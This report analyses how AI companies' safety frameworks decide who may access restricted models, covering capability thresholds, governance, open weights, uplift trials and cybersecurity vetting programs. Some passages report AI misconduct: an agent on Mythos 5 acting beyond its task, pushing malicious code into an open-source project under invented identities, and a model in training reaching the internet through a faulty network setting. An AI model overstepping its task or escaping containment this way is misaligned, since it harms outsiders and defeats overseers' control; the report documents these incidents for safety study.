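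Version 3.4 contains less on the subject. Anthropic lists "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards" among its current protections against chemical and biological weapons. Classifier guards are separate models that check inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones. According to a footnote, the column containing this list only summarizes commitments made elsewhere, but no other part of the current policy defines a trusted user or sets conditions for an exemption.

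| Question | Answer in Anthropic's version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Does risk depend on access style? | Partly: Anthropic distinguishes its products, stolen weights and, for automated research, internal tools |
| Who counts as a trusted user? | Silent |
| What triggers stricter measures? | Thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research |
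| When does a group gain or lose access? | Silent |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and a trust in some cases |
| Does the policy cover internal use? | Yes, mainly through published Risk Reports |
| Does it cover open-weight release? | Silent |
| Is the wording binding? | Firm on procedure, largely discretionary on the level of risk |

The distinction in the first row only roughly matches the columns of an access matrix. Anthropic asks developers to argue that neither "product surfaces" nor stolen weights will make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A chat window and a fine-tuning API are both product surfaces, so a developer could satisfy the wording with one argument that covers both.

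None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's framework concerns cyberattacks, although METR had listed cyber operations among the threat models that version 2.2 covered. No threshold therefore required Anthropic to restrict Mythos on cybersecurity grounds, though these were a main reason the company withheld the model from the public in 2026. Anthropic notes that the policy is only one part of its approach to safety and that it handles other concerns through its usage policy. The restriction may therefore be sensible, but customers can't learn from the framework when it will end.

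### Evidence and the default

A capability threshold only helps if the company can tell when a model has crossed it. Amazon's duty begins when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed the threshold, so an inconclusive test would leave Amazon's access unchanged, at least under that wording. Anthropic reversed the burden of proof in October 2024, when it began requiring an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds.

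OpenAI acted on the cautious reading in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still preparing for release. It had concluded this the night before. Under version 2 of its framework, a Critical capability calls for safeguards during development as well as before deployment, so the classification mattered even though the public did not yet have access.

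Anthropic's threshold for automated research is detailed but still leaves a lot of room for judgement. A model would meet it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The threshold would also be met if the pace of AI progress doubled for reasons plausibly connected with automated research. In Anthropic's example, companies triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Two such years of progress in one would give an improvement of about 81-fold (9 × 9).

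Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and admitted that the threshold had proved hard to define.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" at the time. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data, so the disagreement did not come from a lack of access.

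Four days later, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. On 10 November it told investors that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

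Crossing the threshold does not by itself end anyone's access to a model. Anthropic's plan for this level consists of security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, tests for misalignment, stronger red-teaming and published reports, all of which a company could do without changing its access rules.

The frameworks are even less useful to someone who wants more access. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson asked companies to publish criteria both for widening access and for withdrawing it. Anthropic's policy contains neither, and the conditions that METR catalogues are for stopping whole deployments or development, which is much less targeted than withdrawing fine-tuning from one group while leaving it open to another. A rejected group can mainly infer that the company would need better safeguards or better evidence of safety before widening access.

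### Who decides

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management meant to keep the company to its mission. The officer also checks major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy, and so has a say in some of the largest access decisions. The policy does not assign anyone to judge individual applicants for restricted models.

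Anthropic may sometimes argue that its models add little risk because other companies' models already pose similar dangers. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust gain a stronger role, and both must approve the Risk Report. This safeguard is useful because the argument becomes more tempting as competitors' models improve.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models behind its thresholds. Google DeepMind added a governance section in version 3.1 of its framework, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, describes the section as thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. On its web page *The Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind commits to involving external parties "where required or appropriate",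 so the company decides when to involve them unless a law requires it.

METR found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks. But an accountable body may still make its decision without considering evidence about particular groups and access styles. For example, a board can approve a thorough assessment of a model without considering whether researchers should be able to fine-tune it.

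### Internal use

Companies have added more about internal use since 2024 than about most other kinds of access. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework prominently addressed the risk that a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, could cause harm inside the company. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this much better than the earlier version's single sentence on alignment, but criticizes the proposed safeguards as inadequate. Google DeepMind expanded its oversight of internal deployments in version 3.0 of its safety framework, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

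Anthropic includes some internally deployed models in its Risk Reports, published every three to six months. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Outsiders may therefore learn of the danger a month after staff began to rely on the model, or later if Anthropic is slow to make the determination. For one broad class of misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August concludes that catastrophic harm from external use is unlikely compared with internal use. If so, an access matrix that leaves out a company's own staff omits the group whose use carries more of this risk.

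OpenAI's November document followed two containment failures. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it could not rely on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) alone to contain capable models, and cut its frontier training environments off from the live internet. On 20 September, a model in training still gained limited internet access by exploiting a faulty network setting. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It now has a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

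Once a model moves from training to internal deployment, OpenAI's staff can connect it to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring. It is also introducing safety cases, which require stronger evidence about a model's behaviour throughout training, even though they slow releases. Kembery and Reed wanted a safety case for each style of access. OpenAI's safety cases instead address how the model behaves, which is only part of what determines whether a group should be able to use it.

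Most of these additions protect the company from its models rather than from people who misuse their position. The companies have moved in different directions on insider threats. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its main security standard had to withstand. It argued that dangerous chemical and biological misuse was more likely to come from a widely shared jailbreak than from stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. In April 2026, Google DeepMind raised its security standard for misuse risks by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

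Anthropic goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry. It believes that once AI can automate research, a developer should show that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access could not use a model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require an internal usage policy and controls that even the chief executive could not get around. In an access matrix, this would be a strict rule in the staff row. Anthropic does not promise to follow this recommendation unilaterally.

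### Open weights

Anthropic's policy covers protecting model weights from theft but has no rule about publishing them. Such a rule would matter even for a company that sells hosted access, because it would bind later managers who wanted to change the business.

METR found measures to secure model weights in eleven of the twelve frameworks, all except Naver's. These measures are meant to stop people from obtaining the weights without permission, so they serve no purpose once a company publishes its weights.

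Meta's clause on critical risk could lead to different decisions depending on how people would access the model. The clause depends on whether Meta can mitigate the risk, but it does not specify what kind of access to assume, so Meta would have to choose. If filters on a hosted service could control a dangerous model, Meta could regard the risk as mitigated and continue development. It might reach the opposite conclusion if it planned to offer the same model as a download.

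At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework, and four more joined them later. An earlier index, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named seven that had not yet done so, including several known for releasing model weights: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, NVIDIA, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. NVIDIA has since published its framework.

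### Pledges that companies loosened

Anthropic's 2023 framework and its successors committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated this commitment. The May 2025 version allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the relevant thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. If the company could not put the safeguards in place immediately, it had to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

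Anthropic ended that commitment in February 2026 with version 3.0. Its stated reason is a collective action problem, which no company can solve alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on frontier models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

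Anthropic has replaced the pledge with three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
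- **Competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt a significantly better measure at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

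The first two situations require Anthropic to know what its rivals are about to build, or how safe their unreleased models are, and it concedes that it will often lack this information. The November announcement may bring Anthropic closer to the first situation, since the company expects future models to meet the threshold, but it would still need clear evidence that no rival was close behind.

The third commitment is the most relevant to access. If a competitor introduced a much more reliable way to verify applicants for a restricted biology model, and Anthropic could adopt it at the same cost, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to reach that standard. Published access procedures would make such comparisons much easier, because companies can copy a rival's vetting process only if they know how it works.

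Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge applies more strongly to a pause in development than to restrictions on access. A company that limits a finished model to vetted customers loses some revenue but can continue its research. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 in June 2026 without a guarantee that competitors would do the same.

OpenAI had introduced a competitive exception earlier. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* (2025) describes a clause in version 2 of OpenAI's framework that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause can lower OpenAI's standard to match a competitor's, whereas Anthropic's third commitment can only raise Anthropic's.

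The central phrase of OpenAI's framework, "sufficiently minimize", is also flexible. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents version 2 as setting stronger requirements for what it means to sufficiently minimize a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* disagrees, because the sections on safeguards generally do not specify how confident OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work. It argues that without a level of assurance, the framework is not much of a commitment. The objection is a strong one for access decisions, because two managers could agree on all the evidence about a restricted cybersecurity model and still disagree about whether vetting its customers had sufficiently minimized the risk.

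OpenAI also removed persuasion from its tracked risks in the 2025 revision, arguing that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unconvincing. He accepted that society would have to respond to many aspects of persuasion but thought this did not relieve OpenAI of its own responsibility. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later. By May 2026, OpenAI had also included risk tiers for harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to address legal requirements.

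Anthropic dropped its pause pledge but strengthened its procedural rules in several ways. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep following that description or report noteworthy changes. For example, if it loosened its access controls for biology researchers, it would normally have to disclose this in a later report. The disclosure would leave a record, but it could come months after the new users gained access, and requiring it is weaker than prohibiting the change.

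Until July 2026, Anthropic was to show its unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Now it has to show them to at least 200 employees, and the others get a minimally redacted version. The company cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information. The change leaves fewer people able to notice if the public version omits something important.

The policy is also easy to amend. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences, but outsiders get no waiting period in which to object. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Many of the revisions were minor or added safeguards, but anyone planning around a particular clause would have had to check it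 almost every month that spring.

### Promises made outside the frameworks

The most detailed rules on who may use a restricted model usually appear on product and help pages rather than in the frameworks. Those pages set the entry conditions for Anthropic's verification programs and for OpenAI's Daybreak. The amendment process in Anthropic's policy covers only the policy itself, so Anthropic can change the conditions for a cybersecurity customer without a board vote or an entry in the policy's changelog.

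This arrangement is practical because staff who discover that fraudsters are using a certain kind of document need to change the entry requirements at once, and a board should not have to approve every new form. A company could keep that flexibility by putting the basic rules in its framework and leaving details, such as which documents to upload, on its help page. The framework would define a trusted user, name the person responsible for admissions and state what evidence would justify opening the model to more people.

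In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to that of employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with them and describes further voluntary steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, from July, predates the commitment. It guarantees outside reviewers a copy of the Risk Report in certain circumstances, which is much less than working inside the company. An evaluator who lost embedded access could not appeal to anything in that version.

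## Measuring how risk and benefit change with the kind of access

To fill in one cell of an access matrix, a company has to estimate how much more harm and how much more good a group could do with that kind of access than without it. Researchers call the difference a model makes "uplift". They measure it by giving some people the model, giving similar people only the alternatives, and comparing the results.

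Kembery and colleagues proposed a timetable for evaluation organizations as well as one for companies. Within six months, the organizations would test how each access style changes a model's results on harmful tasks and its resistance to jailbreaks. Within a year, they would compare results for expert and beginner prompters, and for large and small budgets. Last, they would study how tools built around models improve over the years, mainly to inform decisions that a company cannot reverse. Studies published since then cover parts of this programme, but they use different models and tasks, so their results cannot be combined directly in one matrix.

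A company can begin by running the same tasks on the same model in four set-ups.

| Set-up | What the tester learns | Where the result applies |
|---|---|---|
| All safeguards on | What an ordinary user can get, including through jailbreaks | Public chat and API access |
| Safeguards reduced | What the model can do when filters don't intervene | Vetted customers and outside evaluators |
| Fine-tuned | Whether further training removes refusals or adds skills | Fine-tuning APIs |
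| Weights in the hands of a well-funded attacker | The most that anyone could get out of the model | Downloaded weights |

### Safeguards on and off

The first and last rows can differ greatly. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested gpt-oss shortly before OpenAI published its weights. The release version scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained it not to refuse, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. If OpenAI had tested only the release version, it would have recorded a score of zero for a model that anyone could retrain once the weights were public.

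The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) often tests models with safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, explains that its testers want to know the most a model can do, so they give it access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have, and disable the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests. Only a trusted testing partner can do this, so the results give a rough upper limit on what the public can get from the model and a closer estimate for vetted customers who get looser filters. To find out how much the classifiers reduce the risk, a tester would have to repeat the runs with the classifiers on and try to jailbreak the model.

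In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in this way, using seven models and two simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions that nobody had asked for against real people and organizations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

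Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures imply that 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went wrong (21%), compared with 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). These rates are hard to generalize. The runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents used. Some task prompts also contained errors that made the agent believe it could not succeed within the rules. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explicitly tell the agents how they could use the open internet.

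The incident still matters for the row of vetted customers, because an honest security firm that runs a capable agent with reduced filters and open internet access could cause harm by accident. A company usually assesses that row by asking how many applicants might be malicious, which misses this risk, so it should record what the agent does outside its task as well as whether it completes the task.

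### The user's skill, time and tools

The best evidence about the unskilled users in Kembery and Reed's proposed profiles comes from a randomized trial in a biology laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers.

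The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

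After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling of that chance. Before the trial, the researchers had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

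A null result from such a trial doesn't show that access is safe. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, interprets the result as giving some confidence that there was no large effect, which is fair. But the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and someone with more than eight weeks might turn that lead into a finished product.

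Novices gained far more from AI when they worked only at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on three of four tests they beat experts working without AI. The study was small, with 10 participants from outside science and engineering and 47 from within those fields. Safeguards cannot explain the large difference between the two studies. Hong and colleagues found less uplift even with the classifiers off, while 89.6% of participants in the computer study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

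One explanation is that laboratory work requires manual skill, which text can't easily teach. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 paper by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, proposes that wrong advice from the models also contributed. The researchers reread the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task, which began with a planning step at the computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting that step right. The researchers found that only 29 had gone on to use a plan that could have worked, and that the models' advice was often the reason the others hadn't.

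Twelve people completed the task. The success rate for the manual part is 21% if measured against 56, but 41% if measured against 29. So lack of manual skill was probably a smaller barrier than it first appeared, and bad advice was a larger one. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written prompts. A company that cited the 2025 trial to justify giving the public access to a 2026 model would be relying on flaws that the newer model may not have.

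Users also differ in how well they use a model's abilities. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices they were supposed to assist, so the novices weren't using all of the models' abilities. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the models diagnose problems. But participants who used AI more did not do noticeably better at growing cells. More practice with AI may help, but the trial doesn't show how much.

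Testers can vary time and tools more easily when the model does the work itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. It kept improving as AISI let it process more text, up to the limit of 100 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt, so a tester who sets a low token limit will underestimate what a patient user could achieve. The test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result overstates what the model could do against a well-protected company.

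At advertised prices, an attempt of that length cost about $85 with two slightly older Claude models. Many hobbyists could afford that, so user groups differ less in their ability to pay for this kind of attack than a company might expect.

Human trials are much slower and more expensive. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a post published by METR (2026) and written by someone who helped run it. The AI companies released four new frontier models during the trial. Testing four set-ups at each of three skill levels would require 12 trials, or $22.8 million at the same price. The real cost would probably be lower, because most of it is fixed and adding another model for participants to use is easy. The post suggests running trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster automated tests that companies run on every model.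 It also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, since classifiers can take months to build.

Nobody has run a comparable trial on teams of experts designing something new. Such trials would probably be substantially harder, according to the post, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define. A company therefore has to rely mostly on automated tests and expert judgement for the most skilled groups in the matrix.

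Results from automated tests also go out of date quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests of how well models can attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 14% of the easy challenges, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded at 63%. A company that had filled in a cell for GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed to run a new test for GPT-6 Astra.

### Fine-tuning and the release of weights

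The gpt-oss study is the most detailed public example of a company testing how bad a release could be before publishing weights. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training methods to play the part of an attacker who had strong technical skills, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build such a model from scratch. They reduced one version's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

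The testers compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, an OpenAI model available only through the company's servers, which OpenAI had rated below "High" in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's internal tests and worse on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3, and every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless the testers gave it hints.

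OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to its decision to publish the weights. OpenAI was judging its own product, but at least one weakness of the study made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison. The researchers did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models. Other weaknesses made gpt-oss look safer, since the training data was fairly small and a real attacker might have better tools.

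The study measured marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to that from existing technology. Hong and colleagues barred their comparison group from using AI, so their trial instead measured the effect of having AI at all. A company deciding on access today needs to compare its model with the best open-weight model, because anyone it turns away can download that one. Wallace and colleagues warn that companies should also consider absolute risk, because small increases can accumulate over successive releases.

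A company that offers fine-tuning through an API can use the same results as an upper limit on risk, because it can still inspect the customer's training data, filter what the changed model produces and close the account. If the worst-case version is harmless, the API is too, so the company has to test whether those controls would work only when the worst-case version is dangerous.

Published weights need the strictest test because none of those controls remain. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that safeguards hardly impeded the institute's tests of recent open models. METR's proposal to release a model and check it in a trial a few months later works only if the company can then tighten access. A company can't do that with published weights, so it has to gather all the evidence before release and include a margin for tools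 that people might build around the model in later years.

That margin is hard to set. In OpenAI's study, every model failed on the simulated networks when given no hints. Less than a year later, the open model GLM-5.2 completed about 11 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the evidence that open models were nearly useless for attacks on whole networks was soon out of date.

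### How long a restriction matters

Withholding a model delays attackers from getting an equally capable one, and the length of the delay depends largely on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months, citing external data. In its July 2026 study of cybersecurity, AISI compared open models with earlier closed ones on 70 narrow tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on the narrow tasks as the best closed models from February. On the networks, it matched a model from November 2025. The lag was thus four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

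AISI considers the figure from the networks weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The figures apply only to cybersecurity.

If the lag held, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would have appeared between August and November. AISI warned against this prediction because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. A later test supports the warning. According to The Decoder, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but far behind the leading American models. It also helped with exploits and attacks without refusing. The lag can therefore lengthen after a sudden advance at the frontier, and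 a company should recalculate it for each capability it restricts.

Competitors' closed models can also shorten the time a restriction is effective. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's model became the second to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks. GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview. A restriction may still be useful, because the competitor may have strong safeguards of its own. But if the competitor offers similar capabilities to everyone with weaker filters, attackers no longer have to wait for an open model.

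Even a four-month delay can help if defenders use it to find and repair flaws. It helps much less if the company restricts the model so tightly that few defenders can use it. In biology, the same delay may achieve less, because a new vaccine or treatment usually takes far longer to develop than a software update.

### Measuring benefits in the same way

A company should measure benefits with the same set-ups and comparisons it uses to measure risks. To decide whether security firms need looser filters, for example, it could give two similar groups of firms the same software to examine. One group would use the public model, and the other would use a restricted-access version with looser filters. The company would then count the serious flaws each group found and repaired, the hours it spent, and the harmless requests the filters blocked. It could also ask researchers to attempt the same project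 with and without fine-tuning.

Some studies of risk already contain evidence of benefit. In the laboratory trial, novices with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than the others. The same speedup could help a terrorist or a student, so a company can't tell from an uplift score alone whether a given kind of access would do more good than harm. It also has to consider who is in the access group.

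Benchmarks of useful work provide cheaper but weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced 100 routine tasks that test whether an agent can interpret raw experimental data. A high score would suggest that scientists could benefit from the agent, but a company could not tell from the score how much they would gain over their usual methods, or whether they would need looser safeguards to do so.

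Benefits also depend on what existing models can do. A defender gains little from admission to a restricted program if a free open-weight model can do nearly the same work. Open weights have benefits that hosted access can't easily match. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks, and a model that its developer cannot change or withdraw. Open models can also be cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the comparable open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

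### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how a company could combine its evidence. Suppose it offers a model with full safeguards to a million people, and 100 of them (0.01%) would try to use it for a serious attack. If the model raises each attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, the company should expect one additional successful attack (100 × 0.01).

It also considers a vetted program with 1,000 users and fewer safeguards. People who want to cause harm have more reason to apply for this program, so the share of misusers is higher, at 0.1%, or one person. The model adds ten percentage points to that person's chance of success, which gives 0.1 expected incidents. If misusers also steal 1% of the vetted accounts, those ten accounts add another 1.0 expected incident.

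| Source of risk | Users or accounts | Share misused | Number misused | Added chance of success | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public access, full safeguards | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 1% | 1.0 |
| Vetted access, misusers admitted | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Vetted access, accounts stolen | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Vetted access, total | 1,000 | 1.1% | 11 | 10% | 1.1 |

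The vetted program is a tenth as dangerous as public access without theft, but slightly more dangerous with it, even though the program has a thousandth of the users. The two are equally dangerous if misusers steal 0.9% of the accounts. The expected number of additional successes under public access is one, but if the 100 public misusers act independently, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

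Counting the program's benefits can change the conclusion. Suppose the vetted users repair 1,000 serious flaws they would have missed with the public model, and each flaw had a one in a thousand chance of leading to a similar incident. The program then prevents one incident on average. That is much more than 0.1 expected incidents but less than 1.1, so the company's decision depends on how well the program's users protect their accounts.

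The calculation should also account for how long open models take to catch up. If the table's figures cover a year, and attackers can switch to an equally capable open model after four to seven months, withholding public access prevents only about 0.33 to 0.58 incidents that year instead of one. The true figure could be higher if defenders use the delay to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited later.

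The number of users is the only one of these inputs that a company knows well. It can count the misusers and stolen accounts it has detected, but not those it has missed. Stolen accounts can be hard to detect because a careful thief will try to behave like the account's owner. If the true share of public misusers were 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the public model would be expected to cause ten incidents, and no company could currently use its own records to rule out a tenfold error.

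Nobody can measure the added chance of success well either. Trials produce ratios, and a company can't convert a ratio into an added chance unless it knows the attacker's chance of success without the model. At the laboratory trial's estimated ratio of 1.4, the model adds two percentage points for an attacker who would otherwise succeed 5% of the time, but only 0.04 points for one who would otherwise succeed 0.1% of the time. A real attack also requires materials, planning and secrecy, which the trial left out.

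In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a future trial showing fivefold laboratory uplift would be associated with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement about a hypothetical result, but it is one of the few published attempts to connect laboratory uplift to real-world incidents.

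The example treats every incident as equally severe, although an attacker who faces fewer safeguards might do much more damage. It also leaves out accidental harm from agents that exceed an honest user's instructions.

A company can still use such uncertain numbers to compare the risks of the two kinds of access. If it has overestimated the added chance of success by the same factor for both, the expected incident counts will be too high, but their order will stay the same. The order depends on how much more the model helps an attacker once the company reduces the safeguards, which the company can estimate by running the same tasks with safeguards on and off. It would then need better information about stolen accounts, which cause 1.0 of the 1.1 expected incidents in the vetted program.

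## Vetting applicants for restricted models

A company that runs a verification program has to check applicants before it admits them. It also has to keep some control over how people use the model afterwards, because thieves can take over honest members' accounts.

The two best-documented programs are both for cybersecurity. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (CVP) took its present form on 6 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, it combines two earlier programs: one of the same name, which reduced the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and Project Glasswing, which gave access to Mythos to organizations that secure critical software. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that Glasswing began with about 50 participants and added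 150 in June. OpenAI's program, Daybreak, has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since August 2026.

### Permitted work

A company has to define what members may do with the model. In cybersecurity, a list of techniques isn't enough, because penetration testers, whom organizations pay to attack their systems and find weak points, use the same methods as criminals. Testers differ from criminals in having permission, so OpenAI limits Daybreak members to systems that they own, operate or have explicit authorization to test. Its definition of cyber abuse includes otherwise legitimate work done with malicious intent, without authorization, or beyond what the authorization allows.

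A prompt doesn't show whether the user has a contract, so an automatic filter can't easily enforce a rule about permission. Anthropic also bans some activities in every tier, so it can enforce those bans without first working out who the user is. Its help page *Cyber Verification Program* lists mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it fails), damage in the physical world, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent.

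### Choosing the tiers

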